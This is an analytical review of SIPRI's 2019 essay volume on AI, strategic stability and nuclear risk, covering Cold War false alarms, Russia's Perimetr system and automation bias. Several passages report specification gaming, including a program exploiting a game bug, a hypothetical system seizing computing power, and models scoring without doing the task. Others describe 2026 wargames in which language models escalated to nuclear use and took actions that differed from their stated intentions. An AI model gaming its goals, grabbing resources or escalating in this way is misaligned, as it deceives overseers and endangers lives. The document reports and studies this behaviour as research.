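# SIPRI's 2019 volume on artificial intelligence and nuclear risk: Euro-Atlantic perspectives

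## What is the volume, and how does it explain AI?

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk: Euro-Atlantic Perspectives* is a collection of essays about how machine learning and autonomous machines could change relations between nuclear-armed states. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which is independent and studies conflict, armaments and arms control, published it in May 2019. Vincent Boulanin, a political scientist at SIPRI, edited the volume and wrote four of its fifteen chapters. Diplomats were then debating military AI mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that does not deal with nuclear arms, and Boulanin wanted the debate to include nuclear weapons.

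### Where the book came from and whose views it holds

The book grew out of a two-year project funded by the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation. On 22–23 May 2018 SIPRI brought more than 35 academics, officials, soldiers and engineers from 14 countries to Stockholm, and most of the chapters are developed versions of talks given there. Workshops in Beijing (September 2018) and Colombo (February 2019) followed, because the organisers expected AI to affect each region differently. Two more volumes with the same title collected East Asian essays (Saalman 2019) and South Asian essays (Topychkanov 2020). A last workshop, held in New York with the EastWest Institute, drew over 25 participants from across the three regions (EastWest Institute 2019). SIPRI published the project's final report in 2020.

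Part I of the Euro-Atlantic volume (chapters 2 to 4) introduces the technology. Part II (chapters 5 to 8) deals with its past and possible use in nuclear forces, and Part III (chapters 9 to 14) with the dangers and what to do about them. Boulanin wrote the opening and closing chapters (1 and 15).

The fourteen contributors wrote as individuals and none spoke for a government, though two were United Nations officials and one worked for Sweden's defence research agency. Three are American and two Russian. France, Germany, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom have one each, and the other three come from Australia, Israel and New Zealand, so "Euro-Atlantic" fits their workplaces better than their nationalities. Both Russians had posts in Western Europe. Chapter 7 is about US nuclear forces and chapter 8 about Russia's, but no chapter covers the forces of Britain or France, the region's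 other two nuclear powers. Boulanin conceded at the end that the Soviet–US experience of the cold war seemed to have shaped the contributors' outlook a good deal.

### Deterrence and the machinery behind it

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation, which carries little weight if the attacker can destroy the retaliating weapons first. Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped to found the theory, recalled in the foreword to Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013) that it was twelve years into the nuclear era, in 1957, before a US government committee pointed out that the survival of the American force was not assured. The United States responded by keeping some bombers always in the air, putting missiles in hardened silos and sending others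 to sea in submarines. These measures were meant to secure a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack.

The theory also holds, less obviously, that each side should want the other to have this capability, because a government that expects to lose its weapons has a reason to fire them early. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary in the 1960s, told senators he was pleased that the Soviets were protecting their weapons. When some of them asked why, he answered, in Schelling's account, that the Soviets would not think of attacking unless they thought they were vulnerable to an American first strike.

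Retaliation also depends on knowing about an attack and being able to order a response. Early warning systems use radars, satellites and computers to detect a possible missile attack. The US system has to be "unambiguous, reliable, accurate, timely, survivable, and enduring", according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS) *Defense Primer* (2024). After an alert, the president joins an emergency conference with military advisers, and analysts cited by the CRS think the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and communications through which leaders order nuclear use or hold it back. The US architecture has perhaps 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate repeated in the CRS *Defense Primer* (2026). Some states may adopt launch on warning,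 which means launching nuclear weapons after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. This protects the weapons from destruction on the ground but requires trusting the sensors.

### Two definitions of strategic stability

The book's contributors do not all mean the same thing by "strategic stability", a term in its title. Boulanin defines it as a situation in which countries are confident that adversaries cannot undermine their nuclear deterrent, whether by nuclear, conventional, cyber or other means. The core of the wording comes from an essay by Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Russian nuclear forces. Podvig (2012) gave it as the usual meaning of the term, then criticized the concept as having "no useful meaning and virtually no practical value".

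Podvig complained that nobody can say how much retaliation is enough. In the early 1980s US intelligence agencies estimated that the weapons surviving a surprise attack in any one leg of the American force (bombers, land-based missiles or submarines) could destroy about 70 per cent of the Soviet economy's value, and Washington still worried. A Soviet document from the end of that decade put Moscow's own retaliation at about 80 targets, and its drafters seemed satisfied. If Podvig is right, defining stability by confidence makes it depend at least as much on what governments believe about their forces as on the forces themselves. This is a weakness for anyone who wants to measure stability, but less of one for a book about AI, since a government may lose confidence over a rival's software that it cannot inspect.

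In chapter 11, Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy uses another definition, under which nobody has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up nuclear forces. Specialists call the first condition crisis stability and the second arms race stability. James Acton (Carnegie Endowment, 2013) traced this definition to the US arms negotiator Edward Warner, who considered it the narrowest of three common usages. It is also close to a Soviet–US joint statement on arms talks, according to the PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025). Rickli adds two requirements from Lohn and Geist's *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* (2018). Allies under a nuclear guarantee need assurance that their protector will act, and adversaries need reassurance that it will not act unprovoked.

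The two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same case. Suppose a country keeps all its nuclear weapons on four submarines, and a rival begins testing drones that might one day find them. The country buys fifty mobile missiles and adopts launch on warning. It is now confident again that it can retaliate, and the rival, whose own force is safe, never lost that confidence. The pair is stable under Boulanin's definition but not under Rickli's, because the drones gave one side a reason to build up and the purchase may give the other a reason to do the same. Such a response is plausible. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) lists diversifying the arsenal and launch on warning as ways a state might try to preserve its deterrent, and treats launch on warning as destabilizing. Rickli's definition seems more useful for judging AI because it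 considers the effects of a state's response as well as the fear that prompted it.

### What the book means by AI

Boulanin's primer in chapter 2 is for readers who know about missiles but not software. It treats AI as a catch-all term for techniques that let computers solve problems that only human thought had solved before. People stop calling a technique AI once it is in everyday use, so what the term covers changes over time. Boulanin separates narrow AI, which performs a particular task such as recognising faces or playing a game, from artificial general intelligence, which would match or exceed a human's ability to make sense of the world. The volume is about narrow AI. Boulanin wrote that general AI "will remain in the realm of science fiction for the foreseeable future" and that even the most optimistic researchers admitted this. The footnote to that sentence is odd support for the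 claim about optimists, because it cites an article about Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who expected machines to bring about a "singularity" by 2045.

Most of the excitement about AI in the 2010s came from machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data instead of hand-written rules. To write rules that tell cats from dogs, a programmer would have to define the difference mathematically, which nobody knows how to do well. With machine learning, the programmer instead supplies many labelled pictures, and the software adjusts itself until its answers fit the labels. Deep learning, which became the dominant form after 2006, does this with layers of simple computing units loosely modelled on the brain. Early layers respond to edges and corners, and later layers combine these into shapes and eventually into something like "person". Cheap graphics chips and the mass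 of data on the internet made deep learning practical. Boulanin warns against reading too much into the word "learning", because the software finds statistical relationships in past data, which in his view has nothing to do with how people learn.

The weaknesses follow from the method. A system is only as good as its training data, and it may need millions of examples. Face recognition software trained mostly on pictures of light-skinned men made more mistakes with women and with darker-skinned people. Deep networks are also opaque. An engineer can read hand-written rules line by line, but the calculation between a network's input and output makes little sense to a human reader. So it is hard to foresee what the system will do with an input unlike those it trained on. This makes it brittle, meaning that it performs well on the intended task but fails suddenly when the task or the surroundings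 change slightly.

An enemy can exploit these weaknesses. Boulanin cites one experiment in which researchers altered images too slightly for people to notice, and the software mistook a lion for a car or a building. In another, researchers produced patterns that were meaningless to people, and the software identified them as familiar objects with over 99 per cent confidence. Software that can make such errors with high confidence is unreliable for detecting an incoming missile.

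### How to grade an autonomous machine

Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input, by sensing and responding to its environment. The contributors disagree about where it begins. Some reserve the word for machines that choose between courses of action and call simpler ones "automatic" or "automated". Martin Hagström, the Swedish defence researcher who wrote chapter 4, finds no technical difference between them. Boulanin does not settle the question and instead offers three independent scales of autonomy. Phalanx, a weapon Hagström describes, helps illustrate them. It is a gun with its own radar and computer that defends a site or a ship against incoming missiles too fast for a human gunner.

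| Scale | Grades | Where Phalanx falls |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | Operator in active control; operator supervising; no direct oversight | Near the top in automatic mode, when it fires without a further order |
| Sophistication of decisions | Fixed if–then rules; planning with a model of the world; improvement through experience | Near the bottom, since it repeats preprogrammed actions |
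| Functions automated | Running the machine, such as moving or finding faults; carrying out the mission, such as picking targets | Includes the gravest function, the choice and engagement of targets |

Even a crude machine can thus act on its own where it matters most. According to Hagström, Phalanx is acceptable because its crew make sure that nothing nearby could be mistaken for an enemy target before they switch on automatic mode.

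In chapter 3, Dimitri Scheftelowitsch, a computer scientist at TU Dortmund University, describes the parts of such machines. The software turns sensor data into a *state*, its internal description of the situation. A *model* predicts how each possible action would change the state. The *goal* is a function that takes a state and returns either a yes or no, for whether the system has achieved its aim, or a number for how good the state is. A scheduling algorithm then searches for the sequence of actions that, if the model is correct, leads to states that score highly on the goal function.

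Each piece can fail. The state may leave out an important detail. For example, the German driving test includes a picture of a residential road with a ball on it, which warns a human driver that a child may run out. The model relies on estimates and may not account for what other agents will do. In financial "flash crashes", for example, trading programs have reacted to one another's sales by selling more, until prices collapsed.

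Scheftelowitsch considers specifying the goal the most important difficulty, because it would remain even if perception, modelling and computing were perfect. A machine optimizes the function its operator wrote down, which may not be what the operator wanted. One program learned to score in a video game by exploiting a bug. A sufficiently capable mail-delivery system might try to take over all available computing power to work out the shortest route. Military goals are harder to specify because they come with legal and political limits. Scheftelowitsch doubts that existing law and policy can always yield goals precise enough for a machine, and concludes that where they cannot, governments must decide whether they want autonomy at all before engineers start work. The argument is sound, but it applies mostly to machines that act and less to software that only sorts data for an analyst, though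 somebody still has to define what that software treats as important.

### Hagström's two difficulties

Hagström considers what this means for somebody who has to buy and field a weapon. The laws of war require a commander to foresee a weapon's effects, so the user must be able to predict its behaviour, but the enemy must not, because they could use any regularity to deceive it. Secrecy helps with ordinary weapons because only the user has read the manual. With machine learning, the user has no manual that explains the weapon's behaviour, yet an enemy can still search for blind spots by trial and error, as the researchers did with their altered lion. Hagström considers it as hard to prove that such a weapon has no exploitable pattern as to prove that it will behave as intended.

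The other difficulty is a lack of data. Machine learning does worse than equations where physicists already have good ones, as they do for the forces on an aircraft. It does best where there are no equations but plenty of examples, so Hagström expects it to be useful for recognising targets, spotting anomalies, sifting surveillance footage and advising operators. But many military problems have neither equations nor examples. Developers of a new weapon, for instance, have no recordings of its use. They can simulate data, but the software will then learn only what the simulation's designers thought to include. Nuclear war is the extreme case, because nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack.

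### The primer seen from late 2026

The assumption that an AI system does one job is out of date. By late 2026 a single general-purpose model can write software, translate, interpret photographs, prove theorems and carry out multi-step tasks on the web, though its makers did not build it for any one of these. Researchers still dispute whether this amounts to general AI in Boulanin's sense, and the models remain uneven at open-ended work, but the subject no longer belongs to science fiction. The misjudgement was common at the time. Lohn and Geist also described the AI of 2018 as impressive "but specialized". The primer presented the generative adversarial network, a pair of networks that compete to make and detect fake images, as the most promising new development. The transformer, a network design that Google researchers had introduced in 2017, turned out to matter far more, but the primer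 does not mention it.

Some of the weaknesses have shrunk as a result. A current model can often take on a new task from a description or a handful of examples, where a 2019 system needed a large labelled set. If shown the ball in the road, it will usually mention the child. Operators can state goals in ordinary language, which eases Scheftelowitsch's problem but doesn't remove it. Developers still train models to maximise a score, and models still learn ways to score well without doing the task. Hagström's shortage of data has eased least for the data that matter most to early warning, because a model can't learn what radar returns from a real nuclear attack look like from any amount of internet text.

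Large models are still opaque. Researchers can now trace some of what happens inside one, but they cannot explain its behaviour fully enough to guarantee what it will do in an untested situation. Models also still make confident errors, though in a new form. The old classifier put 99 per cent on a meaningless pattern, while a current model may respond in fluent, assured prose to a question it cannot answer. This arguably makes Hagström's problem of certification worse. A few days of trials could expose many of the failings of a 2019 image classifier. A current model is much harder for a testing officer to assess because it is right most of the time, words its mistakes as smoothly as its correct answers, and might do a far wider range of things.

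## How far had the two largest nuclear powers automated their forces?

Decades before deep learning, the United States and the Soviet Union put computers that followed hand-written rules into their nuclear forces. John Borrie of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research reviews that history in chapter 5, and Boulanin surveys possible uses of the newer technology in chapter 6. Page Stoutland of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, covers US forces in chapter 7, and Petr Topychkanov of SIPRI covers Russia's in chapter 8.

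Both countries automated the detection of an attack and the transmission of orders much further than the decision about how to respond. They had little choice about detection, because people cannot process raw radar data in the few minutes available during a missile attack. Topychkanov reports that missile defence and early warning drove much of Soviet computer science. By some estimates, Soviet research in these two fields cost more from the 1950s to the early 1970s than the missile and space programmes together. Early systems also gave false alarms. In 1960 a US radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents.

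### Three false alarms and what caught them

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a large Soviet strike. Borrie explains that somebody had mistakenly loaded a war exercise tape onto a live computer, and that NORAD found the error by checking its radars separately. US designers had included several independent kinds of sensor to allow such checks, but the Soviet system did not always have them.

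Drawing on declassified records, the National Security Archive calls the story of the wrong tape a distortion. Software that simulated an attack was running as a test on NORAD's computers, its output somehow reached the live display, and nobody could reproduce the failure afterwards. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, without the president aboard. According to a later Archive posting, the screens showed 1,400 missiles, and NORAD concluded eight minutes later that an attack was under way. The check that Borrie credits seems to have worked more slowly than he implies.

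A faulty computer chip that cost 46 cents caused the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD constantly sent test messages to other command centres, with zeros in place of the number of incoming missiles, and the chip changed some of the zeros to twos. Podvig (2023) reconstructed the events in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*. At 02:25 on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, the duty controller had sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD reported at 02:28 that no sensor had detected anything. Even so, the Pentagon called a conference at 02:39, and ten minutes later raised it to a level that could bring in the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. One display reported that 220 missiles had already landed. An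 airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Ending the alert took 33 minutes. Three days later, the fault recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

Satellite and radar readings revealed the error, as in 1979. But the officers could see those readings from early on and still gave great weight to a screen of random numbers. Podvig concludes that "having a human in the loop does not really guarantee anything". He adds that if the screen had shown an AI system's assessment, a call to NORAD might not have helped, because the people there might not have known how the software produced it.

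Borrie also writes that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, heard by telephone that night that 220 missiles were on their way, then 2,200, and prepared to wake President Jimmy Carter before a third call cancelled the alarm. Kimball (2019) gives the same date, but in 2012 the National Security Archive placed the calls in November 1979, citing a memoir by Robert Gates, a former White House official, who blamed exercise tapes. June seems more likely, because the alarm that month began at an hour that fits a call at three in the morning, and the National Security Archive later published a note by William Odom, the assistant who rang Brzezinski, about the conference of 3 June: "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie".

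On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite system misidentified light reflected off clouds as missile plumes, and the computer reported five launches from the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had no other information that could establish whether the attack was real. He judged that it was not, partly because he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles when the Soviet response would be massive.

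The contributors disagree about what Petrov did next and how much it mattered. Frank Sauer of Bundeswehr University Munich writes in chapter 10 that Petrov chose not to report the alert and so prevented a probable nuclear escalation. According to Topychkanov, Petrov did report it, as a false alarm. He had no authority to launch anything, the satellites were one of several sources of warning, and the others did not support the alert. Topychkanov's version fits better with an interview in which Petrov said that nobody could affect the computer's operation, because silence would then have left the computer's alarm unchallenged.

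Topychkanov still thinks the risk of a mistaken order was high, because he believes the Soviet Union planned to launch on warning until the end of the cold war. Some specialists believe Moscow would have waited for nuclear explosions on its own soil. If they are right, the danger was smaller than Sauer suggests. Petrov's contribution was valuable in either case, because he knew something about how a war would start that was not in the satellite data.

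### Perimetr

The Soviet government went furthest with automation in planning for its own destruction. It feared that an American strike would kill the leaders or cut them off before they could order a response. In 1974 it began work on Perimetr, a system for starting a mass retaliation with whatever weapons remained, and Perimetr entered service in 1985. Topychkanov describes its operation as follows:

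1. A person activates the system, or it activates itself when sensors on land, at sea, in the air and in space confirm a nuclear attack.
2. Perimetr sends a yes-or-no request to the General Staff. If the president is alive and within reach, the General Staff passes on the question and relays the answer.
3. If no answer comes, the request goes to the Cheget, the "nuclear briefcase".
4. If there is still no answer, it goes to any command centre of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate the land-based missiles.
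5. If nobody has answered at any level, Perimetr starts the retaliation.

Authorised commanders can see each change of status and cancel it at any stage.

Borrie gives a different account of the last step. He uses "Perimetr" only for a set of rockets that broadcast launch orders by radio as they fly, and calls the larger system Dead Hand. (Topychkanov avoids that name because he finds no support for it in open Russian sources.) In Borrie's account, the leaders first issue a preliminary command. If sensors then indicate a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and the links to the leadership have failed, launch authority passes to the few officers on duty in a deep bunker, who can fire the rockets. Borrie therefore calls the system semi-automated, and the National Security Archive describes it in much the same way, but Stoutland cites it as a case in which missiles would fly without a human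 in the loop.

Boulanin adds to the confusion in the volume's introduction by writing, in his summary of chapter 8, that Russia decided in 2011 to reactivate its "fully automated" command systems. Topychkanov wrote in that chapter that autonomy had never replaced the human in the loop, and 2011 is only the year when the commander of the rocket forces confirmed that Perimetr was working again.

Topychkanov's claim is also true only up to a point, because people control the system only until the situation it was built for arises. In Borrie's version, somebody has to act to launch the missiles, whereas in Topychkanov's they launch unless somebody stops them, and the last step comes when nobody is left to do so. Topychkanov partly concedes this when he says that the design also allows "fully automated operation".

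Accounts differ on whether the complete system went into operation, and nobody outside the Russian military can say which is right. Topychkanov reports that according to *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a 2001 book edited by Podvig, only the command rockets did. Valery Yarynich, a former officer of the rocket forces and the General Staff, said in 2009 that the complete system worked and that the military kept upgrading it.

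One argument for Perimetr was safety. Borrie explains that because it assured retaliation, Soviet leaders could switch it on in a crisis and wait, instead of launching early on a doubtful warning. But they kept it secret from the United States, so it could not make American leaders more cautious. The United States had similar rockets but never connected them to such a system, for fear of an accident.

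Russia froze Perimetr in 1995 as relations with the West improved, but did not dismantle it, and officials have never explained why they revived it. Topychkanov doubts that it still serves its purpose, arguing that too little of Russia's arsenal would survive an American strike for a mass retaliation. The Soviet Union had 39,197 warheads in 1985, while Russia had about 6,850 in 2018, of which 1,420 were deployed strategic warheads. But the late Soviet document mentioned earlier set the retaliation needed at about 80 targets, which suggests that a small surviving force might be enough. Victor Esin, a former chief of staff of the rocket forces, said in 2018 that Perimetr was working but would lose its value if the United States left the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles and deployed such missiles in Europe. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. Dmitry Medvedev, a former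 Russian president, brought up the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with Donald Trump in July 2025, but his remark is poor evidence of how the system works now.

### Borrie's dumb-bell

Borrie compares nuclear command to a dumb-bell. One weight is the detection of an attack, and the other is everything that happens after the decision to respond. Machines already do much of the work in both. The bar between them is assessment and decision, which people have so far handled. Borrie insists that the weights must not touch, because a fault in the warning system could then pass straight into the response. He draws on Charles Perrow and Scott Sagan, scholars of accidents in complex organisations, and Paul Bracken, a scholar of nuclear command. They warned that parts of such a system can interact in ways nobody foresaw.

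The human check on a launch can also weaken while people remain in place. Borrie cites Bruce Blair, a former US Air Force officer, who argued that missile crews following preset instructions in a bunker are really part of an automated system. The duty officers in Borrie's account of Dead Hand would be in the same position if they worked through a checklist as they had in training. Opaque software could have a similar effect on people higher up by giving them a conclusion they cannot examine, especially if they are prone to automation bias (trusting a machine despite their own doubts).

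The image is useful, but it uses one length to represent both the time people have and their ability to understand what they are looking at. Machine learning could improve one and harm the other. Software that recognised a launch sooner would give a president more time, but that time would be less useful if nobody could explain why the software had raised the alarm.

### Where machine learning might enter

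Stoutland expected the modernisation of US nuclear forces to bring machine learning in as a matter of course. The programme would cost over $1 trillion in 30 years, including more than $40 billion for command and control and early warning, and it would replace old equipment with digital systems that produce far more data. He gives three main examples:

- **Radar.** Early-warning radars have to tell missiles from aircraft and birds. Better sorting could mean fewer false alarms.
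- **Guidance.** Cruise missiles fly close to the ground and must avoid hills and tall buildings. Machine learning could help them to navigate and find their targets.
- **Cybersecurity.** Software that has learned to recognise malicious programs could protect the networks that carry warnings and orders.

The case for using machine learning in radar is the most attractive, but little evidence supports it. Stoutland's source for the improvement is a comparison of learning algorithms in radar ornithology, which, unlike missile warning, has plenty of recordings to learn from. Better radar software would not have prevented the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, because the false data came from computers rather than the sensors. It could have helped in a case like Petrov's if its training data had included the reflections that caused the false alarm. Stoutland worries that the performance gains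 "may prove irresistible" before anybody understands how the systems fail. He compares this with the spread of computer networks, whose builders did not foresee the security problems.

Boulanin expected machine learning to improve early warning considerably but to change little in command and control, because command systems were already highly automated and the new algorithms were too opaque and unpredictable to use there. He added that governments could already automate command further with ordinary rule-based software, but seemed to agree that they should not. This is his strongest reason, because it would still hold if AI improved. Perimetr is evidence for it, since it was built with 1980s technology. Boulanin did expect modest gains in command and control, such as protection against jamming and long-endurance drones that could relay messages when satellites fail.

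Governments have largely kept to that restraint over launch decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, retired US general Shanahan (2025) sees a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in those decisions. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Robert Peters (2026) wants the US military to use large language models to study how conflicts escalate, but even he thinks that reducing human involvement in launches would probably do more harm than good.

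US plans for AI in the stage before a launch decision now go further than Boulanin expected. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop. Peter Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, reports that the military is exploring AI to distinguish real threats from space debris and solar reflections. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* also predicts that AI will arrive first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools. Congress declared in the defence act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's order. According to Hays, the United States has made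 no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points.

Decision-support tools still belong to the bar of Borrie's dumb-bell. Hays rates software that sorts information in command centres as a medium risk, because it changes how leaders see the battlefield and may bias them. He considers the risk high if people treat a system's advice as authoritative in a fast-moving crisis. In TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*, Air Force and Space Force officials rule out a machine deciding alone to use nuclear weapons, but say that humans must be in "or at least on" the loop. A person "on the loop" usually supervises a machine that proceeds unless somebody stops it, as Perimetr does in Topychkanov's account.

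### Poseidon and the B-21

Nuclear delivery already involves some autonomy, since missiles steer themselves after launch. Boulanin thought uncrewed aircraft and submarines could change delivery more than machine learning would, because they can stay out for long periods and, unlike missiles, return. He noted that a solar-powered drone had flown for 26 days in 2018. Leaders could send an uncrewed craft towards a target during a crisis and still recall it, as long as they could communicate with it.

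Russia's Poseidon shows why that condition matters. It is a nuclear-powered underwater vehicle that can carry a nuclear warhead and is to be launched from a submarine. Boulanin gives its reported range as 10,000 kilometres and its speed as 56 knots, so a full-length journey would take about four days. It has to operate autonomously because nobody can steer a deep underwater vehicle remotely over such distances. Topychkanov writes that commanders could in theory supervise it throughout, using antennas trailing on long wires, but he doubts that they could do so in combat without losing the connection or giving away its position. A ballistic missile can't be recalled either, but its flight lasts only about half an hour, while Poseidon might be out of contact for days as the war or crisis changed.

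The US Air Force has done the opposite with the B-21 Raider, a new bomber for both conventional and nuclear missions. Early plans described it as "optionally manned", or able to fly with or without a crew. But General Robin Rand, who then led the Air Force's nuclear command, said in 2016 that the service planned to have a crew aboard, particularly because of the nuclear mission. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who quotes Rand in chapter 9, attributes the difference to Russia having less confidence in its forces. But in 2012 the head of Russia's long-range aviation did not foresee an uncrewed nuclear bomber until the 2040s.

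Topychkanov wrote that Russia meant to bring Poseidon into service by 2027. In June 2025, *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, still said that Poseidon would reportedly have autonomy once Russia deployed it. In October 2025, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia had launched a Poseidon from a submarine and run its nuclear power unit for the first time. The US B-21 bomber first flew in November 2023.

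## How could AI lead to nuclear war, according to the contributors?

Chapters 9 to 13 describe five main routes from military AI to nuclear war. In nearly all of them, people still give the order to use nuclear weapons, but only after AI has misled them or made them fear that their own weapons are vulnerable.

### A false warning that people believe

Horowitz starts chapter 9 with a scenario about early warning. A state adds machine learning to its warning system because software can spot patterns faster than people can. The software is right so often that officers stop questioning it. Then it reports an attack that is not happening, and an officer in Petrov's position passes the report on as genuine. Leaders who have adopted launch on warning then have minutes to decide whether to launch. Horowitz considers both this scenario and a system with no officer unlikely, but he thinks research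 on automation bias shows that the danger is real.

In chapter 11, Rickli describes how errors could arise closer to the top of the chain of command. He expects "AI advisers" that assess a nuclear threat and plan a response. Nobody can retrace how such software reached its conclusion, so a leader can only accept or reject it, and an enemy may have forged some of the data. Rickli estimates that there are about 30 minutes to respond to an attack. Analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service say a US president would have less than 10 of those minutes, so the pressure to accept the software's answer would be greater than Rickli suggests.

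The evidence for automation bias is good, though most of it comes from outside nuclear command. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, cites an experiment in which people who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. They missed events that the aid had not flagged, and they followed its bad advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, find the same problem in accidents involving Tesla cars, airliners, and US Army and Navy air defences.

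Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied who is most prone to automation bias. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task, with advice from a person or an AI system, and varied how competent they said the adviser was. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a warning officer given a brief introduction to AI could be more likely to trust it too much than one given none. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and other research suggests that people grow warier of algorithms as the stakes rise.

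Rickli had no AI advisers to study in 2019, but Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then simultaneously chose an action, which did not have to match what they had announced. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Over 21 games and 329 turns, no model chose a concession. Claude crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, but only because a rule simulating accidents had escalated its choice.

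These contests had a winner, which may have encouraged aggression, and newer models have since replaced all three. The models' inconsistency matters more to Rickli's argument than their aggression. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) summarizes research that found that rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changes what models decide. Some recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. A leader who received one recommendation would not know that a second run might have produced a different one. The earlier wargames reviewed in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) also showed no predictable pattern in when the models escalated.

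The least plausible step in this path is the one from a wrong report to a launch. In the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, other sensors failed to support the warning, and their readings would have been the same even if an officer had been gullible. The path becomes more plausible if one program combines the radar and satellite data, because a single error could then look like agreement between independent sensors. Boulanin expected militaries to use machine learning for this kind of cross-analysis. Officers could also trust software too little. Horowitz now describes a "trust gap", in which people distrust software that has become reliable. Officers might then ignore a program that had correctly identified a warning as false.

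### Losing at machine speed

Horowitz thought in 2019 that the greatest risk might come from AI in conventional forces. His argument has four steps:

1. AI allows one country to fight faster than human operators could.
2. A weaker nuclear-armed rival fears that it could lose the war, and perhaps its leaders, before it had time to decide anything.
3. The rival gives commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons, or adopts launch on warning. In the worst case it decides to strike first.
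4. If it has not already struck, an accident or misjudgement in a crisis sets off weapons that slower procedures would have held back.

Horowitz adds that this danger comes from speed, whether or not the weapons are autonomous, so hypersonic missiles could have a similar effect. He qualified this in a 2026 article, arguing that AI differs from other fast weapons because people are also tempted to hand over their judgement to it.

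Sauer explains in chapter 10 how automation speeds up warfare. Armed forces work through a targeting cycle in which they find, fix, track, select and engage a target, then assess the result. Automation can shorten every stage, and the side that finishes first has the advantage, so each side's automation gives the other a reason to automate more. Sauer also worries that the two sides' algorithms could react to each other and escalate before anybody had time to step in. Rickli gives an example of how oddly such programs can behave. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a hacking contest between autonomous systems. One system stopped halfway through, and another repaired some damage but crippled the machine it was meant to protect.

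Project Maven, a US military programme, shows how far the first step has gone. The book describes it as a tool that searches drone video in place of analysts, which covers only the first three stages of the cycle. Rickli reports that it was meant to let soldiers process data two or three times faster. Several chapters say the project was reportedly due to end in 2019, after protests by employees of Google, which supplied the technology. This seems to be a misreading, since the articles they cite are about Google's contract. Rickli himself quotes a prediction that the Pentagon could keep refining the software as it chose.

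The prediction was right. Maven, now a Palantir system, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

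Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the war could not test the later steps. Horowitz himself now questions them, because nuclear-armed states already plan for losing a conventional war under time pressure and a faster defeat need not change what they would do. He makes an exception for countries whose conventional and nuclear forces share command systems. Payne's games give the original fear a little support. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the two effects, and a language model's reaction to a deadline is weak evidence of how a government would react.

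### Retaliatory forces that seem exposed

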